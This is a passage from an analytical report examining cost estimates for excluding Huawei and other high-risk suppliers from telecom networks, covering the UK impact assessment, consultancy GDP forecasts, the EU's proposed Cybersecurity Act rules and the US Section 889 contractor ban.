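The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews the government's impact assessments, rejected DCMS's first version. According to the RPC's opinion, *Telecommunications Security Bill* (2020), DCMS had not supported its assumptions about the number of masts, the cost of replacing equipment or the effect on prices. The committee accepted the revised version as "fit for purpose" in September 2020, after DCMS provided more information and explained which data were confidential. It still wanted better evidence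 on points including the cost to operators of overseeing Huawei equipment, the effects on trade and whether full exclusion was worth its higher cost. DCMS had given the committee information about the cost to Huawei's British business but left it out of the published assessment.

The committee also asked how readers should interpret a break-even share above 100 per cent. Its opinion gives shares of 165 and 124 per cent, while the published assessment gives 16 and 12 per cent. The committee's figures are about ten times as large, most likely because of a misplaced decimal point.

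### "Up to £2 billion", and the operators' own figures

Oliver Dowden, the minister in charge of DCMS, had announced the policy on 14 July 2020. PoliticsHome's *Government u-turn on Huawei to cost £2bn and delay 5G rollout* reported his warning of costs of up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years. In his *2020 Statement on Huawei*, Dowden said the January decision to cap Huawei's share had cost up to £1 billion and delayed the rollout by a year. The ban on new purchases would add up to £500 million and another year, and removal by 2027 would add hundreds of millions more and a further delay.

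The two estimates are numerically compatible but do not seem to cover the same things. DCMS's highest undiscounted figure for the restriction is £1,996 million, which may be where "up to £2 billion" came from. In a written answer a week later, the junior minister Matt Warman (2020) described the £2 billion as the cost to operators of removing Huawei from 5G, whereas DCMS's total includes full fibre.

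The operators' own forecasts depended on the age of their equipment. In January 2020 BT estimated that keeping Huawei under the 35 per cent cap would cost £500 million over five years. Huawei supplied about two-thirds of BT's 4G network, and Watson said engineers would have to visit 4,000 extra sites. Yet BT kept its estimate at £500 million after the July decision. Its mobile equipment lasts seven or eight years, so BT would have replaced much of it by 2027 anyway.

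By contrast, Petty told MPs that the 35 per cent cap would have had no material effect on Vodafone, since Huawei supplied only about a third of its radio network. Complete removal would cost the company money because it had just modernised its 4G equipment, but he would not give the amount in public. Computer Weekly's *UK comms industry counts the cost of Huawei tech ban* (2020) reported that Vodafone had estimated a cost of about €200 million in February 2020. That is probably not the cost of replacing British masts, because DCMS cites news from the same month that Vodafone was removing Huawei from its European core networks, and Petty said its British core contained no Huawei equipment.

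Computer Weekly also reported that both companies had put the cost of removing Huawei from all their mobile networks, including 3G and 4G, in the "small billions" each. They wanted at least five years to do it. They gave these warnings days before the government's decision, when they had good reason to emphasise the cost. BT's chief executive said the company could continue its 5G and fibre programmes without a significant effect on its timetable, but two weeks later Watson told MPs that reaching the same coverage as 4G would probably take a year to a year and a half longer.

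All of these are forecasts from 2020. Strand Consult, a Danish telecom consultancy, argues that European operators' accounts show only marginal costs from phasing out high-risk suppliers. Its claim covers operators in the European Union that chose to make the change, and these may have been the ones facing the lowest costs.

DCMS promised a review of the powers by 1 January 2026, but the government does not appear to have published one. The UK Parliament's *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* requires a separate review, with a first report due by mid-November 2026. That review covers only sections 1 to 13, which contain the general security rules for operators and not the powers over vendors. The government began gathering evidence for this review in August 2026, according to its *Call for evidence on the impact and effectiveness* (2026).

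Even the review that DCMS promised might not have shown the cost, because DCMS planned to judge the policy by whether operators complied, and thought it would need no data beyond what it collected to check this. Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003* accordingly concerns compliance with the 12 requirements that ministers had placed on operators. Martin's *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (2026) reports that in August 2026 ministers asked Parliament for similar powers over suppliers to the energy, water, transport and health sectors and to data centres.

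## Forecasts of higher prices, slower rollout and lost output, and what followed

The British government expected its restrictions on Huawei to delay 5G by two to three years but left the cost of the delay out of its £1.6 billion estimate. Consultancies working for Huawei and for the mobile operators did estimate that cost, and their totals were much larger, at up to £18.2 billion for Britain and €40 billion for 31 European countries in 2035 alone. Both figures depend heavily on how much 5G adds to economic growth, which nobody knew when the consultancies made their forecasts in 2019 and 2020.

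### How fewer bidders become lower GDP

Oxford Economics, a British forecasting firm, produced two studies for Huawei. *The Economic Impact of Restricting Competition in 5G Network Equipment* (2019) covered eight countries and estimated that such restrictions would raise 5G investment costs by 8 to 29 per cent over a decade. In its central scenario, costs rose by almost $1 billion a year in the United States, and the loss of GDP in 2035 ranged from $2.8 billion in Australia to $21.9 billion in the United States. Six months later, *Restricting competition in 5G network equipment throughout Europe* (2020) extended the analysis to 31 European countries.

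In these forecasts, fewer suppliers compete for each contract without Huawei, so the remaining ones charge more. Operators have fixed budgets, so they reach fewer people with 5G each year. Businesses then get the technology later, productivity grows more slowly, and GDP ends up lower than it would have been.

To estimate the price increase, Oxford Economics used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Huawei had about 35 per cent of the European market. Oxford Economics assumed that Ericsson and Nokia would take over all of Huawei's share in proportion to their own, which would raise the index by 1,291 points.

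It then estimated prices in several ways. Two versions of a textbook model of competition among a few large firms gave increases of 16 and 24 per cent. A simulation that competition authorities use to assess mergers gave 9 per cent. Evidence from 11 past mergers suggested that prices rise by 2.43 per cent for each 100 points on the index, which gave the highest estimate:

p = 2.43% × 1,291 / 100 = 31%

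Oxford Economics limited how far any country could differ from the worldwide range, then used 9, 19 and 29 per cent as its low, central and high cases for Europe.

The later links are simpler. If covering one more person with 5G costs k, a price increase of p raises the cost to k × (1 + p). With an unchanged budget, an operator that would have covered N people now covers

N′ = N / (1 + p)

Suppose 5G would have added g to economic growth in a given year. The country loses the share of that growth that corresponds to the missing coverage, and by 2035 the losses add up to

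L = Y × Σ g × (1 − N′/N)

where Y is GDP and the sum runs over the years in which coverage is behind. Oxford Economics fed the result into a model of the world economy and also counted the operators' extra spending as lost productivity, but that spending is small next to GDP.

| 31 European countries | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in investment cost | 9% | 19% | 29% |
| Extra investment a year | €1.4bn | €3.0bn | €4.5bn |
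| Growth that 5G adds each year | 0.15% | 0.15%, rising to 0.30% by 2025 | 0.30% |
| Fewer people covered in 2023 | 29m | 56m | 78m |
| GDP lost in 2035 | €12bn | €40bn | €85bn |

### Britain, step by step

In its central case, Oxford Economics expected a ban to cost British operators an extra €374 million a year. This is 19 per cent of their 5G investment, which implies a total of about €1.97 billion a year.

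The forecast shortfall in 2023 was 7.3 million people. Under the formula, this implies that about 46 million people, roughly two-thirds of the population, would have had 5G coverage without a ban. With prices 19 per cent higher, the same money covers 46 ÷ 1.19, or 38.7 million. The formula also gives shortfalls of 3.8 million and 10.3 million in the low and high cases, close to the published figures of 3.9 million and 10.2 million, so it describes this part of the model well.

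Coverage is 16 per cent lower than it would have been, so Britain loses 16 per cent of the growth that 5G brings. If that gap lasted until 2035, the lost growth would add up to 0.7 per cent of GDP, or about €21 billion if the British economy is then worth roughly €3 trillion. Oxford Economics' figure is €4.4 billion, which is about what the same calculation gives if the gap closes after four to five years.

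Oxford Economics seems to have expected British coverage to catch up in the 2020s, yet it still showed a loss in 2035 and called it permanent, because it reduced growth in the years when coverage was behind and never added faster growth later. A factory that gets 5G three years late would normally get the benefits three years late. On that view, the loss would be large for a few years, then fade to nearly zero by 2035.

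### Which assumptions matter most

Oxford Economics took 5G's contribution to growth from an Australian government research bureau's list of 19 estimates of how past technologies, including steam engines, railways and electricity, affected productivity. The estimates range from 0.01 per cent a year for wider household internet access to 0.75 per cent for information technology. The central case ends at 0.30 per cent, close to the middle of the list. The low case uses 0.15 per cent, the estimated gain from countries' move from second- to third-generation mobile networks, which is the closest precedent on the list.

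The estimated loss from late coverage is proportional to how much 5G is assumed to add to growth. If 5G adds half as much as assumed, the European loss falls from €40 billion to about €20 billion. If it adds as little as household internet access did, the loss nearly disappears.

Oxford Economics also assumed that a 10 per cent increase in equipment prices raises the cost of the whole rollout by 10 per cent. But operators also pay for masts, labour, power and the links that connect each site to the network, and banning Huawei does not obviously make those more expensive. If equipment is half of the total cost, a 19 per cent increase in its price raises the total by 9.5 per cent. The British shortfall in 2023 then falls from 7.3 million people to 4 million, and the European GDP loss falls to about €22 billion. Using the halved growth figure as well reduces the loss to about €11 billion, close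 to the published low case.

The highest price estimate, 31 per cent, depends on a figure of 2.43 per cent, which Oxford Economics describes as the median effect of the 11 mergers. However, the middle value in its own chart is 1.0 per cent, and the average is about 2.1. Using a median of 1.0 lowers the estimate to 13 per cent and the midpoint of the four price estimates from 20 to about 14.5. In addition, the mergers involved brewers, supermarkets, petrol stations and a bookshop chain, which sell in very different ways from companies bidding for a few large network contracts.

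The American result is harder still to defend. Ericsson and Nokia already had close to 90 per cent of the North American market, and the US government had already shut Huawei out of 5G, so a ban should barely change prices. In the European study, Oxford Economics kept every country's estimate between 8 and 29 per cent, which is two points below the worldwide minimum and two points above the maximum. The December study has exactly the same range. If Oxford Economics used the same rule there, it assigned the United States a price increase of at least 8 per cent however little Huawei sold.

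Oxford Economics made other choices that lowered its total, leaving out the cost of replacing Huawei equipment already in use, the loss of Huawei's research, and any rise in operators' borrowing costs. It accepted that prices would rise less if another supplier expanded to take Huawei's place, but in 2020 it assumed that Samsung's share would not change. Strand Consult, the consultancy that disputes operators' cost claims, now lists Samsung alongside Ericsson and Nokia as a supplier of European 5G networks.

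The forecasts also include no gain for the companies that replace Huawei. In the central case, Sweden loses €1.1 billion in 2035 and Finland loses €400 million. But Ericsson is based in Sweden and Nokia in Finland, so some of the extra €3 billion a year that European operators would pay for equipment would stay in Europe as profit and wages.

### Assembly's estimates for Britain

Assembly, a British telecom research firm, estimated how long a restriction would delay the rollout and added up the benefits that Britain would miss in that time. Its report for the operators' trade body Mobile UK, *The Impact on the UK of a Restriction on Huawei* (2019), relied on discussions with EE, Three and Vodafone. It put the delay at 18 months for a partial restriction and two years for a full one, because Huawei's rivals would need nine to 18 months to match its technology and because operators would first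 have to replace Huawei's 4G equipment.

Huawei commissioned an update the following year, after the government had ordered the removal of its 5G equipment by 2027 and accepted a rollout delay of up to three years. Computer Weekly's *5G roll-out delay could see £18.2bn hit to UK economy* breaks down the estimated loss.

| Benefits lost | Partial restriction, 18 months (2019) | Full restriction, 24 months (2019) | Removal by 2027, three years (2020) |
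|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | £2.5bn | £3.8bn | £10bn |
| Mobile sector | £1.2bn | £1.8bn | £4.7bn |
| Related industries | £0.5bn | £0.7bn | £2bn |
| Rest of the economy | £0.4bn | £0.6bn | £1.5bn |
| Total | £4.5bn | £6.8bn | £18.2bn |

The yearly benefits come from a 2017 report published by the British government. It estimated that the mobile sector would contribute £198 billion to GDP in 2030 if Britain led the world in 5G, and £164 billion if it continued on its existing path. Assembly's benefit for 2030, £34.4 billion, is the difference between the two. Over the decade, the differences add up to £173 billion. Assembly therefore counted the extra gain from being a global leader as lost. A country that adopts 5G at an ordinary pace would not have had most of that gain anyway.

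The totals follow from Assembly's yearly figures: £2.2 billion in 2021, £4.6 billion in 2022, £7.3 billion in 2023 and £10.3 billion in 2024. The first two add up to £6.8 billion. The £18.2 billion matches a three-year delay from the middle of 2021 to the middle of 2024. The same delay would cost £14.1 billion if it started in January 2021 and £22.2 billion if it started in January 2022.

Assembly assumed that once the delay ended, Britain would immediately get the full benefits for that year, as if there had been no delay. This allows a complete catch-up and no lasting loss, the opposite of Oxford Economics' treatment of delay. Assembly rightly called its assumption conservative. If a three-year delay pushed the whole schedule back by three years, the loss up to 2030 would be £93 billion.

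Assembly's *Regional and consumer impact of a delayed 5G roll-out* (2020), also written for Huawei, divided the £173 billion among the regions and found that £108 billion of it lay outside London and the South East. Telecoms Tech News (2020) reported that delays put this £108 billion at risk, but that was the entire ten-year benefit in those regions. Assembly still estimated that a delay would cost the whole country £18.2 billion.

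Halving the assumed benefit of 5G cuts Assembly's totals exactly in half, and the others by close to half.

| Forecast | Who paid | What it measures | Published | 5G benefit halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Economics, United States | Huawei | GDP in 2035 | $21.9bn | about $11bn |
| Oxford Economics, Australia | Huawei | GDP in 2035 | $2.8bn | about $1.4bn |
| Oxford Economics, 31 European countries | Huawei | GDP in 2035 | €40bn | about €20bn |
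| Assembly, 2019, full restriction | Mobile UK | Total over the delay | £6.8bn | £3.4bn |
| Assembly, 2020 | Huawei | Total over the delay | £18.2bn | £9.1bn |

The rows are not directly comparable because Oxford Economics' figures cover one year and Assembly's cover the whole delay. Everyone who paid for these forecasts opposed a ban or had to bear its cost, and the consultancies had reason to know which results their clients wanted. But the consultancies published enough of their methods for outsiders to break down the totals, which the British government did not do for its largest figure.

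### What happened to coverage

Oxford Economics forecast that under a restriction, 800,000 fewer Danes, or 13 per cent of the population, would have 5G coverage in 2023. Two of Denmark's three mobile networks, with about 62 per cent of subscribers, had relied entirely on equipment that Strand Consult calls untrusted. Both switched suppliers as they upgraded from 4G to 5G, which Strand Consult says did not delay the rollout. In June 2026 the network-testing firm OpenSignal ranked Denmark first among 29 European countries, with average download speeds of 226 megabits per second.

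A coverage shortfall of 13 per cent of the population would have been hard to miss, although speed in 2026 is a different measure from coverage in 2023, and Denmark is a small, flat country where 5G is comparatively easy to build. The Danish operators avoided the cost of removing fairly new equipment because they timed the switch to coincide with an upgrade. But they still bought from a smaller group of suppliers, so the forecast price increase should have slowed them down.

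Comparisons between cities seem to point the other way. The testing firm MedUX ranked Berlin first in Europe for 5G quality and found that 89.6 per cent of its people had coverage, according to Developing Telecoms' *The 5G landscape in Europe*. London had the second-lowest reliability score. Germany has kept far more Huawei equipment than most of Europe, and Strand Consult estimates that 58 per cent of German mobile sites still use Huawei equipment for 5G.

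TelcoNews UK reported that one explanation for London's poor results was that suppliers had struggled to replace Huawei's equipment quickly, which delayed improvements. It also reported median 5G download speeds of 115 megabits per second in London and 185 in Glasgow. Both cities are under the same ban, so the ban alone cannot explain why Glasgow's speed was about 60 per cent higher. Slow replacement may explain some of the gap if London had more Huawei equipment than Glasgow. Crowding or the difficulty of finding sites for masts could also explain some of it.

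A comparison of many countries would be better than one of two cities. Strand Consult cites a study by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, that used data on 39 countries from the GSMA, the mobile operators' global trade body. The study found no evidence that replacing high-risk vendors slows 5G deployment or weakens network performance. This is evidence against the largest forecasts, but a delay of a few months could easily go undetected among the other differences between the countries.

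Any such study has a deeper problem, because countries did not adopt bans at random. Governments found it easier to act where operators used little Huawei equipment or were about to replace it, so the countries with bans may have been the ones where a ban was cheapest. Equipment could also remain in use after a ban. The journalist Hartmann reported that Chinese suppliers' share of 5G networks fell from 100 per cent in late 2019 to 41 per cent in late 2024 in Belgium, and from 61 to 44 per cent in Romania, although both countries had restrictions in place.

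No clean comparison of coverage with and without a ban exists, partly because American chip sanctions affected Huawei's products even in countries with no ban. The pandemic also disrupted the rollout plans that the forecasters used as their starting point.

### What happened to prices and spending

The effect on equipment prices is the hardest part of the forecasts to check, although the other effects follow from it. Operators negotiate privately and keep the terms confidential, and the price of a base station depends on the software, maintenance and volume discounts that come with it. The British government forecast price increases of 12.5 per cent and Oxford Economics 19 per cent, while operators gave Assembly figures of 20 to 25 per cent. None of these forecasts has been tested against actual contracts.

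The available evidence is indirect. Strand Consult argues that operators in Denmark, Norway and Belgium reported no significant cost increases or delays when they changed suppliers. Operators would have had good reason to complain to their governments and shareholders about a 19 per cent increase. But a smaller increase might not be visible in a company's accounts, and Strand Consult has argued for restrictions since 2019.

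There is better evidence on whether operators' budgets are fixed, as the forecasters assumed. In early 2020 BT told investors that it would meet the cost of the British cap by bringing forward spending it would have made later. This counts against the assumption, since a company that spends earlier does not have to build less. Strand Consult puts the annual cost at 2.4 per cent of BT's network investment.

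Vodafone, which still had governments to persuade, took the opposite position a week later. It told investors that it could not justify a large increase in spending to replace modern 4G networks, and would have to delay 5G in any country that required it to replace them.

Whether the fixed-budget assumption holds probably depends on how fast a government wants the equipment removed. Strand Consult estimates that Deutsche Telekom would need €1.1 billion to replace its Huawei 5G radio equipment in Germany, and that it spends about €300 million a year on radio equipment there. Strand Consult makes the comparison to show that replacement is a one-off cost. Over three years, however, replacement would take more than the company's entire radio budget, leaving nothing for expansion. Over eight years, it would take less than half, and much of the old equipment would have been due for replacement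 anyway.

The forecasts have been least accurate about the last step, from 5G to productivity. In its central and high cases, Oxford Economics expected 5G to connect huge numbers of sensors and support uses that need an almost instant response, such as driverless vehicles and remote surgery. Those uses largely depend on "standalone" 5G, in which the core of the network is also 5G. According to GSMA figures in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), only 1.3 per cent of 5G coverage in the EU was standalone by mid-2025. The rest ran on 4G cores and mostly gave users a faster version of what they already had, which is how Oxford Economics described its low case. This was equally true of countries that kept Huawei and those that removed it, and the growth that a ban was supposed to delay has mostly not arrived anywhere in the EU.

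### The European Commission's proposal

In 2020 the European Union left the decision on Huawei to its member states and issued voluntary recommendations known as the 5G toolbox. Hartmann reported that almost five years later 17 countries, including the largest economies, still had no comprehensive plan to reduce their dependence on Huawei and ZTE. In January 2026 the Commission proposed making the toolbox compulsory as part of a revised Cybersecurity Act. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026), the draft would require operators to remove a supplier's components from key parts of their mobile networks within three years of the Commission designating it as high-risk. The rule would also cover companies controlled from a designated country through intermediaries.

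The European Commission estimated that replacing high-risk vendors' radio and core equipment would cost €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years, or €10.2 billion to €12.9 billion in total. This covers removal, new equipment and labour. The Commission assumed that these vendors supply 32 to 40 per cent of the equipment and that operators replace 10 to 15 per cent of their equipment each year in any case.

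The Commission may have costed the wrong share of the high-risk equipment. It wrote that 30 to 45 per cent would have to be replaced over the three years, but operators would have replaced that much without the law, at 10 to 15 per cent a year. The law would force them to replace the other 55 to 70 per cent early. If the Commission costed the first share instead of the second, its estimate is too low, possibly by half.

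The Commission thought it unlikely that operators would pass the whole cost on to customers. It said that if they did, each mobile subscriber would pay at most €6.50 to €8.30 "over three years". But a table in the same document shows that, with 520 million subscribers, this is the cost for one year. Over three years it would be about €20 to €25.

The Commission also counted €2 billion a year in new sales for trusted suppliers and called the result a net benefit to the economy. This is wrong because operators would have spent the money on equipment anyway, so Europe gains only Ericsson's and Nokia's profit on the sales and perhaps some jobs. The €2 billion is also less than the yearly cost. The European Parliament's research service found that the Commission had made a strong case for reform but left several gaps in its analysis, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity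 Act impact assessment gaps*.

Other organisations have published estimates that differ enormously, largely because they cover different things.

| Source | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strand Consult | 5G radio equipment in Germany | €2.5bn |
| European Commission | 5G radio and core equipment in the EU | €10.2bn to €12.9bn |
| GSMA | Mobile, fixed and transport networks in the EU | €30bn to €40bn |
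| Chinese Chamber of Commerce | All losses to the EU economy | about €370bn |

The GSMA's estimate, in *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks*, uses data from its members, who would pay for the removal. It is about three times the Commission's, but it includes fixed broadband and the links between sites. The GSMA and Connect Europe, which represents European operators, also objected to the timing, arguing that the proposal takes too little account of how often companies renew their networks.

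The Chinese Chamber of Commerce counted more than €100 billion in direct losses and €80 billion in indirect ones such as rebuilding systems. The remaining €190 billion or so covers effects less directly tied to what anyone would pay, and has the same weakness as the 2035 GDP forecasts.

Strand Consult supports the Commission's range but expects the actual cost to be lower. It estimates that the share of high-risk equipment has fallen from about 45 per cent a few years ago to 30 per cent, and will be 20 to 25 per cent by 2028, when it expects the law to take effect. It also says the cost will fall on about 30 of Europe's roughly 100 mobile networks, those whose owners chose Huawei or ZTE for 5G after the EU had warned against it.

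A lower share in 2028 would reduce the cost of the European law, but not necessarily the cost of excluding the vendors. Strand Consult expects a Polish law to account for about five percentage points of the fall. Polish operators will pay for that replacement whether Polish or European law requires it. An estimate that starts in 2028 omits their costs, although some governments may have acted sooner because they expected a European rule.

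The proposal would also reach beyond telecoms by letting the Commission restrict components from high-risk countries in 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and cloud computing. The Commission gave no cost estimate for these sectors because it has not decided which products to restrict. It plans to study the alternatives and the costs in each sector before restricting products there.

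## Federal purchasing bans on telecom equipment, antivirus software and drones

Purchasing rules can affect far more than the telephone companies that bore most of the costs described so far. The ban in Section 889 of the American defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 covers telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and certain radios and cameras from three other Chinese companies, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. An engineering firm or a hospital can lose its federal contracts because it uses a banned router in a back office.

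In July 2020 the FAR Council, which writes the government's buying rules, estimated the cost to business at $12 billion or more in the first year, including about $11 billion for declarations. It expected the paperwork to take 1.8 million hours a year by 2026, worth about $175 million at the 2020 wage rate.

### Part A and Part B

Part A of the law, in force since August 2019, bars agencies from buying covered equipment, or any system that uses it as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology. The rule also applies to subcontractors at every level.

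Part B, the contractor-use ban, took effect a year later. Whenever an agency signs, extends or renews a contract, the ban applies the same test to equipment that the seller uses anywhere in its own business. It binds only the firm that signs the contract with the government, but it covers even the smallest purchases and ordinary commercial goods.

A firm can usually comply with Part A by checking the parts list of what it sells. To comply with Part B, it has to know what equipment its own offices, warehouses and phone lines use, including equipment it did not choose.

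### One contractor's costs

A hypothetical engineering firm earns $2 million a year designing buildings for a federal agency and has Huawei network equipment in a warehouse that does no federal work. Part A barely affects the firm because it delivers drawings, but under Part B the warehouse equipment puts all of its federal business at risk.

A federal contractor begins with a "reasonable inquiry", a search of the information it already has about who made its equipment, and does not have to commission an audit. Compliance can still be difficult. Hikvision cameras are covered only if the contractor uses them for purposes such as public safety or guarding critical infrastructure, and it may need a lawyer to decide whether its use qualifies. A landlord may own the cameras, and a foreign office may have no internet provider that avoids Huawei equipment. The FAR Council asked companies about the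 landlord and internet problems when it issued the rule.

Once the firm finds the Huawei equipment, it must declare the equipment with every offer, naming the maker and model and explaining the use. If the firm finds more during a contract, it has one business day to report the discovery and ten more business days to describe its response.

The declaration does not make the firm eligible, so the firm must then replace the equipment or get a waiver. Under the original rule, an agency could grant one waiver per case, ending no later than 13 August 2022. The firm had to justify the delay, list all the covered equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan for removing it. The agency had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, and notify Congress, though an agency short of time could choose another bidder instead.

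| Step | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rules and training staff | 32 hours × $94.76 | $3,032 |
| Declarations | 10 offers × 3 hours × $94.76 | $2,843 |
| Waiver request | 160 hours × $94.76 | $15,162 |
| Replacing the equipment | assumed | $40,000 |
| Total | | $61,037 |

The hours and the wage are the council's assumptions, while the number of offers and the replacement cost are invented. If the firm keeps 8 per cent of its federal sales as profit, it earns $160,000 a year from them and will probably pay. A firm with the same equipment but only $200,000 in federal sales would need almost four years' profit to cover the cost, and might stop bidding. The council expected some firms to leave, which would reduce competition and raise the prices agencies pay.

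### How the regulators reached $11 billion

The estimate appeared in the government's daily journal of rules and notices, as the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020). The main calculation is short:

cost = firms × declarations per firm × hours × wage

102,792 × 378 × 3 × $94.76 = $11.0 billion

The number of firms is the average number that won federal contracts each year from fiscal 2016 to 2019. Together they won about 38.9 million awards a year, an average of 378 each. Officials estimated three hours per declaration based on their own judgement. The wage is the hourly pay of a fairly senior civil servant (grade GS-13), doubled to cover overheads and benefits.

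| Cost to business | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations with each offer | $11.0bn | $2.2bn |
| Reading the declaration rule, 20 hours | $735m | $150m |
| Reading the contract clause, 8 hours | $78m | $16m |
| Training, 4 hours | $147m | $15m |
| Reports of equipment found during contracts | $7m | $4m |
| Searching the firm's own operations | no estimate | no estimate |
| Removing and replacing equipment | no estimate | no estimate |
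| Phase-out plans for waivers | no estimate | no estimate |
| Total | at least $12bn | at least $2.4bn |

The council estimated the government's own first-year costs at a separate $11 billion, assuming that an official would also spend three hours on each declaration.

This estimate depends mainly on the 378 declarations. At three hours each, they would take the average contractor 1,134 hours a year, more than half of one employee's time, and cost about $107,000. But Part B is about the firm itself, so the answer rarely changes from one offer to the next. If the first declaration takes three hours and each of the other 377 takes five minutes, the total falls from $11 billion to about $334 million.

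Counting only awards, however, lowers the council's estimate, because losing bidders have to make declarations too. If there are three offers for every award, as the council assumed in a later rule, the same calculation gives $33 billion.

The fall in the estimated cost to $2.2 billion in later years has no good explanation either. The council counted only new contractors after the first year, yet the July rule required every bidder to make a declaration with every offer, every year. On the council's own assumptions, the second year should have cost about $11 billion again. In the paperwork section of the same notice, the council put the annual burden of these declarations at 116.6 million hours. It planned to replace them with a yearly declaration, but said that its cost figures did not yet reflect this.

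So the estimate for the declarations was probably too high in the first year. The three costs without an estimate could be large, and the council said that better information would "very likely increase" its figures. It had no reliable data on how much covered equipment contractors used or what they would pay to replace it. One of the few pieces of evidence was the Rural Wireless Association's view that the law would affect at least a quarter of its member carriers. Some of those carriers could also claim money for the same equipment from the FCC's replacement programme, so adding the programme's cost to the law's would count some equipment twice.

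### From 120 million hours to under two million

Six weeks later the council changed the rule, as it had planned. Under the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–09; Introduction* (2020), a firm can skip the question about covered equipment in each offer if it declares once a year in the government's contractor database that it uses none, but firms that use such equipment must still answer every time.

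The council expected the change to spare only 20 per cent of firms the repeated declarations in the first year. That is strange, since in July it had assumed that just 5 per cent of contractors would have to report covered equipment found during a contract. It valued the saving at $2.2 billion, less $331 million for learning and completing the new form. The difference is almost $1.9 billion, but the council printed $1.6 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the cost of the remaining paperwork at $8.8 billion in *Department of Defense, General Services Administration, National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (2020).

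The official estimate then collapsed.

| Date | Hours a year | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 119.8 million | Part B, with a declaration in every offer |
| December 2020 | 96.9 million | Part B, after the yearly declaration |
| September 2023 | 1.84 million | Parts A and B |
| May 2026 | 1.84 million | Parts A and B |

The December figure comes from the Federal Register's *Submission for OMB Review; Prohibition on Contracting with Entities Using Certain Telecommunications* (2020), and the 2023 figure from the Federal Register (2023). In the latest estimate, from the Federal Register's *Information Collection; Prohibition on Contracting With Entities Using Certain Telecommunications* (2026), officials expected 987,978 firms to spend an average of just under two hours each.

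The number of firms rose almost tenfold from the 102,792 in the first calculation, while the hours fell by 98 per cent. Most of the original cost therefore came from asking the same firms the same question hundreds of times, and the council could remove that cost without letting more Huawei equipment into contractors' networks.

All four figures are forecasts, and companies did little to test them. The agencies received four comments on the first version in 2020, none about the number of hours, and no comments in 2023. They did not explain in either the 2023 or the 2026 notice why the figures fell. A two-hour estimate of the time needed to fill in a form might leave out most of the work of a firm that spent weeks tracing its cameras.

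### A later rule with a different balance

GAO's *Department of Defense; General Services Administration; National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (B-335652, 2023) reviews the October 2023 interim rule for the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law that lets the government order agencies and contractors to exclude or remove a particular supplier's products. Section 889 names its companies in the statute, but the Supply Chain Security Act lets officials add new ones, so contractors have to keep checking a government database for new orders.

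The agencies estimated that the 2023 rule would cost the public about $106 million a year for ten years. That has a present value of about $904 million at a discount rate of 3 per cent and $745 million at 7 per cent. GAO gives $745 million at 3 per cent and $903 million at 7 per cent, which must be the wrong way round.

The same agencies expected 6,113 firms to spend two hours each on the paperwork. At $94.76 an hour, that is about $1.2 million, or roughly 1 per cent of the yearly cost. The rest must come from other work, such as learning the rule and checking for orders. If paperwork is a similar share of the cost of Section 889, its $175 million of paperwork is a small part of what contractors spend. The two rules differ too much to scale one up from the other, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume that costs fell as much as hours did.

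### Waivers and enforcement

In 2020 the council assumed 20,000 waiver requests a year but said it had "no data" behind the number. At 160 hours each, the requests would have cost about $303 million, which the council left out of the $12 billion.

Later estimates suggest that far fewer firms had anything to disclose. In 2026 officials expected 990,206 responses from 987,978 firms, or about 2,200 more responses than firms. If the extra responses are mostly detailed disclosures and reports, about one contractor in 440 files one of these. Some of the others may have removed equipment before their first declaration, and some may not have searched thoroughly.

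Waivers mattered in foreign aid, where contractors work in countries that rely on Huawei networks. In December 2021 the US Agency for International Development was telling its contracting staff how to apply a "Modified Foreign Assistance Waiver", according to the Professional Services Council's *USAID 12-16-21 889 Update Email* (2021). Cynthia Smith of Humentum, an association of non-profit organisations, told members that the State Department was seeking a six-year extension of its own waiver. The August 2022 limit did not apply to waivers from the director of national intelligence, which can have no expiry date.

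Enforcement relies heavily on the declarations. A contracting officer can generally accept a firm's answer unless there is reason to doubt it. A false answer is a breach of contract and can lead to termination. Contractors told the council that they also feared lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. In 2023 the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which runs the government's main purchasing catalogues, found that some catalogue contracts still offered prohibited items. The inspector general criticised the agency for relying on contractors' assurances and for doing too little about repeat offenders.

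Both sides cite cost figures with weaknesses. The council soon replaced the $11 billion estimate that critics use, and the later paperwork estimates that supporters use cover a system in which many firms may do little more than tick a box.

### The 2026 proposal

The 2019 and 2020 rules were still interim in June 2026, when the council proposed a replacement as part of a rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation. The proposal is dated 23 June, with comments due a month later (Wiley, *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, 2026). A second batch of proposals, covering other parts of the regulation, followed in September, with a last batch expected before the end of the year (Wiley, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026).

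The proposal would abolish the separate declaration. A firm that submits an offer would thereby state that it complies, unless it attaches a disclosure. Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026) describes several other changes:

- Firms would have 72 hours to report a problem, in place of one business day.
- Selling, maintaining or testing covered equipment, or doing warranty work on it, would not in itself count as using it. Nor would an employee's use of a personal phone.
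- "Critical technology" would mean technology without which a system cannot work adequately. The present definition refers to a list of advanced technologies under export control.
- "Produced" would include designing equipment or licensing the intellectual property in it, as well as manufacturing it.

The first two changes would make compliance easier, but the last could make it harder because a firm may have to find out who designed or licensed a component that carries another company's name.

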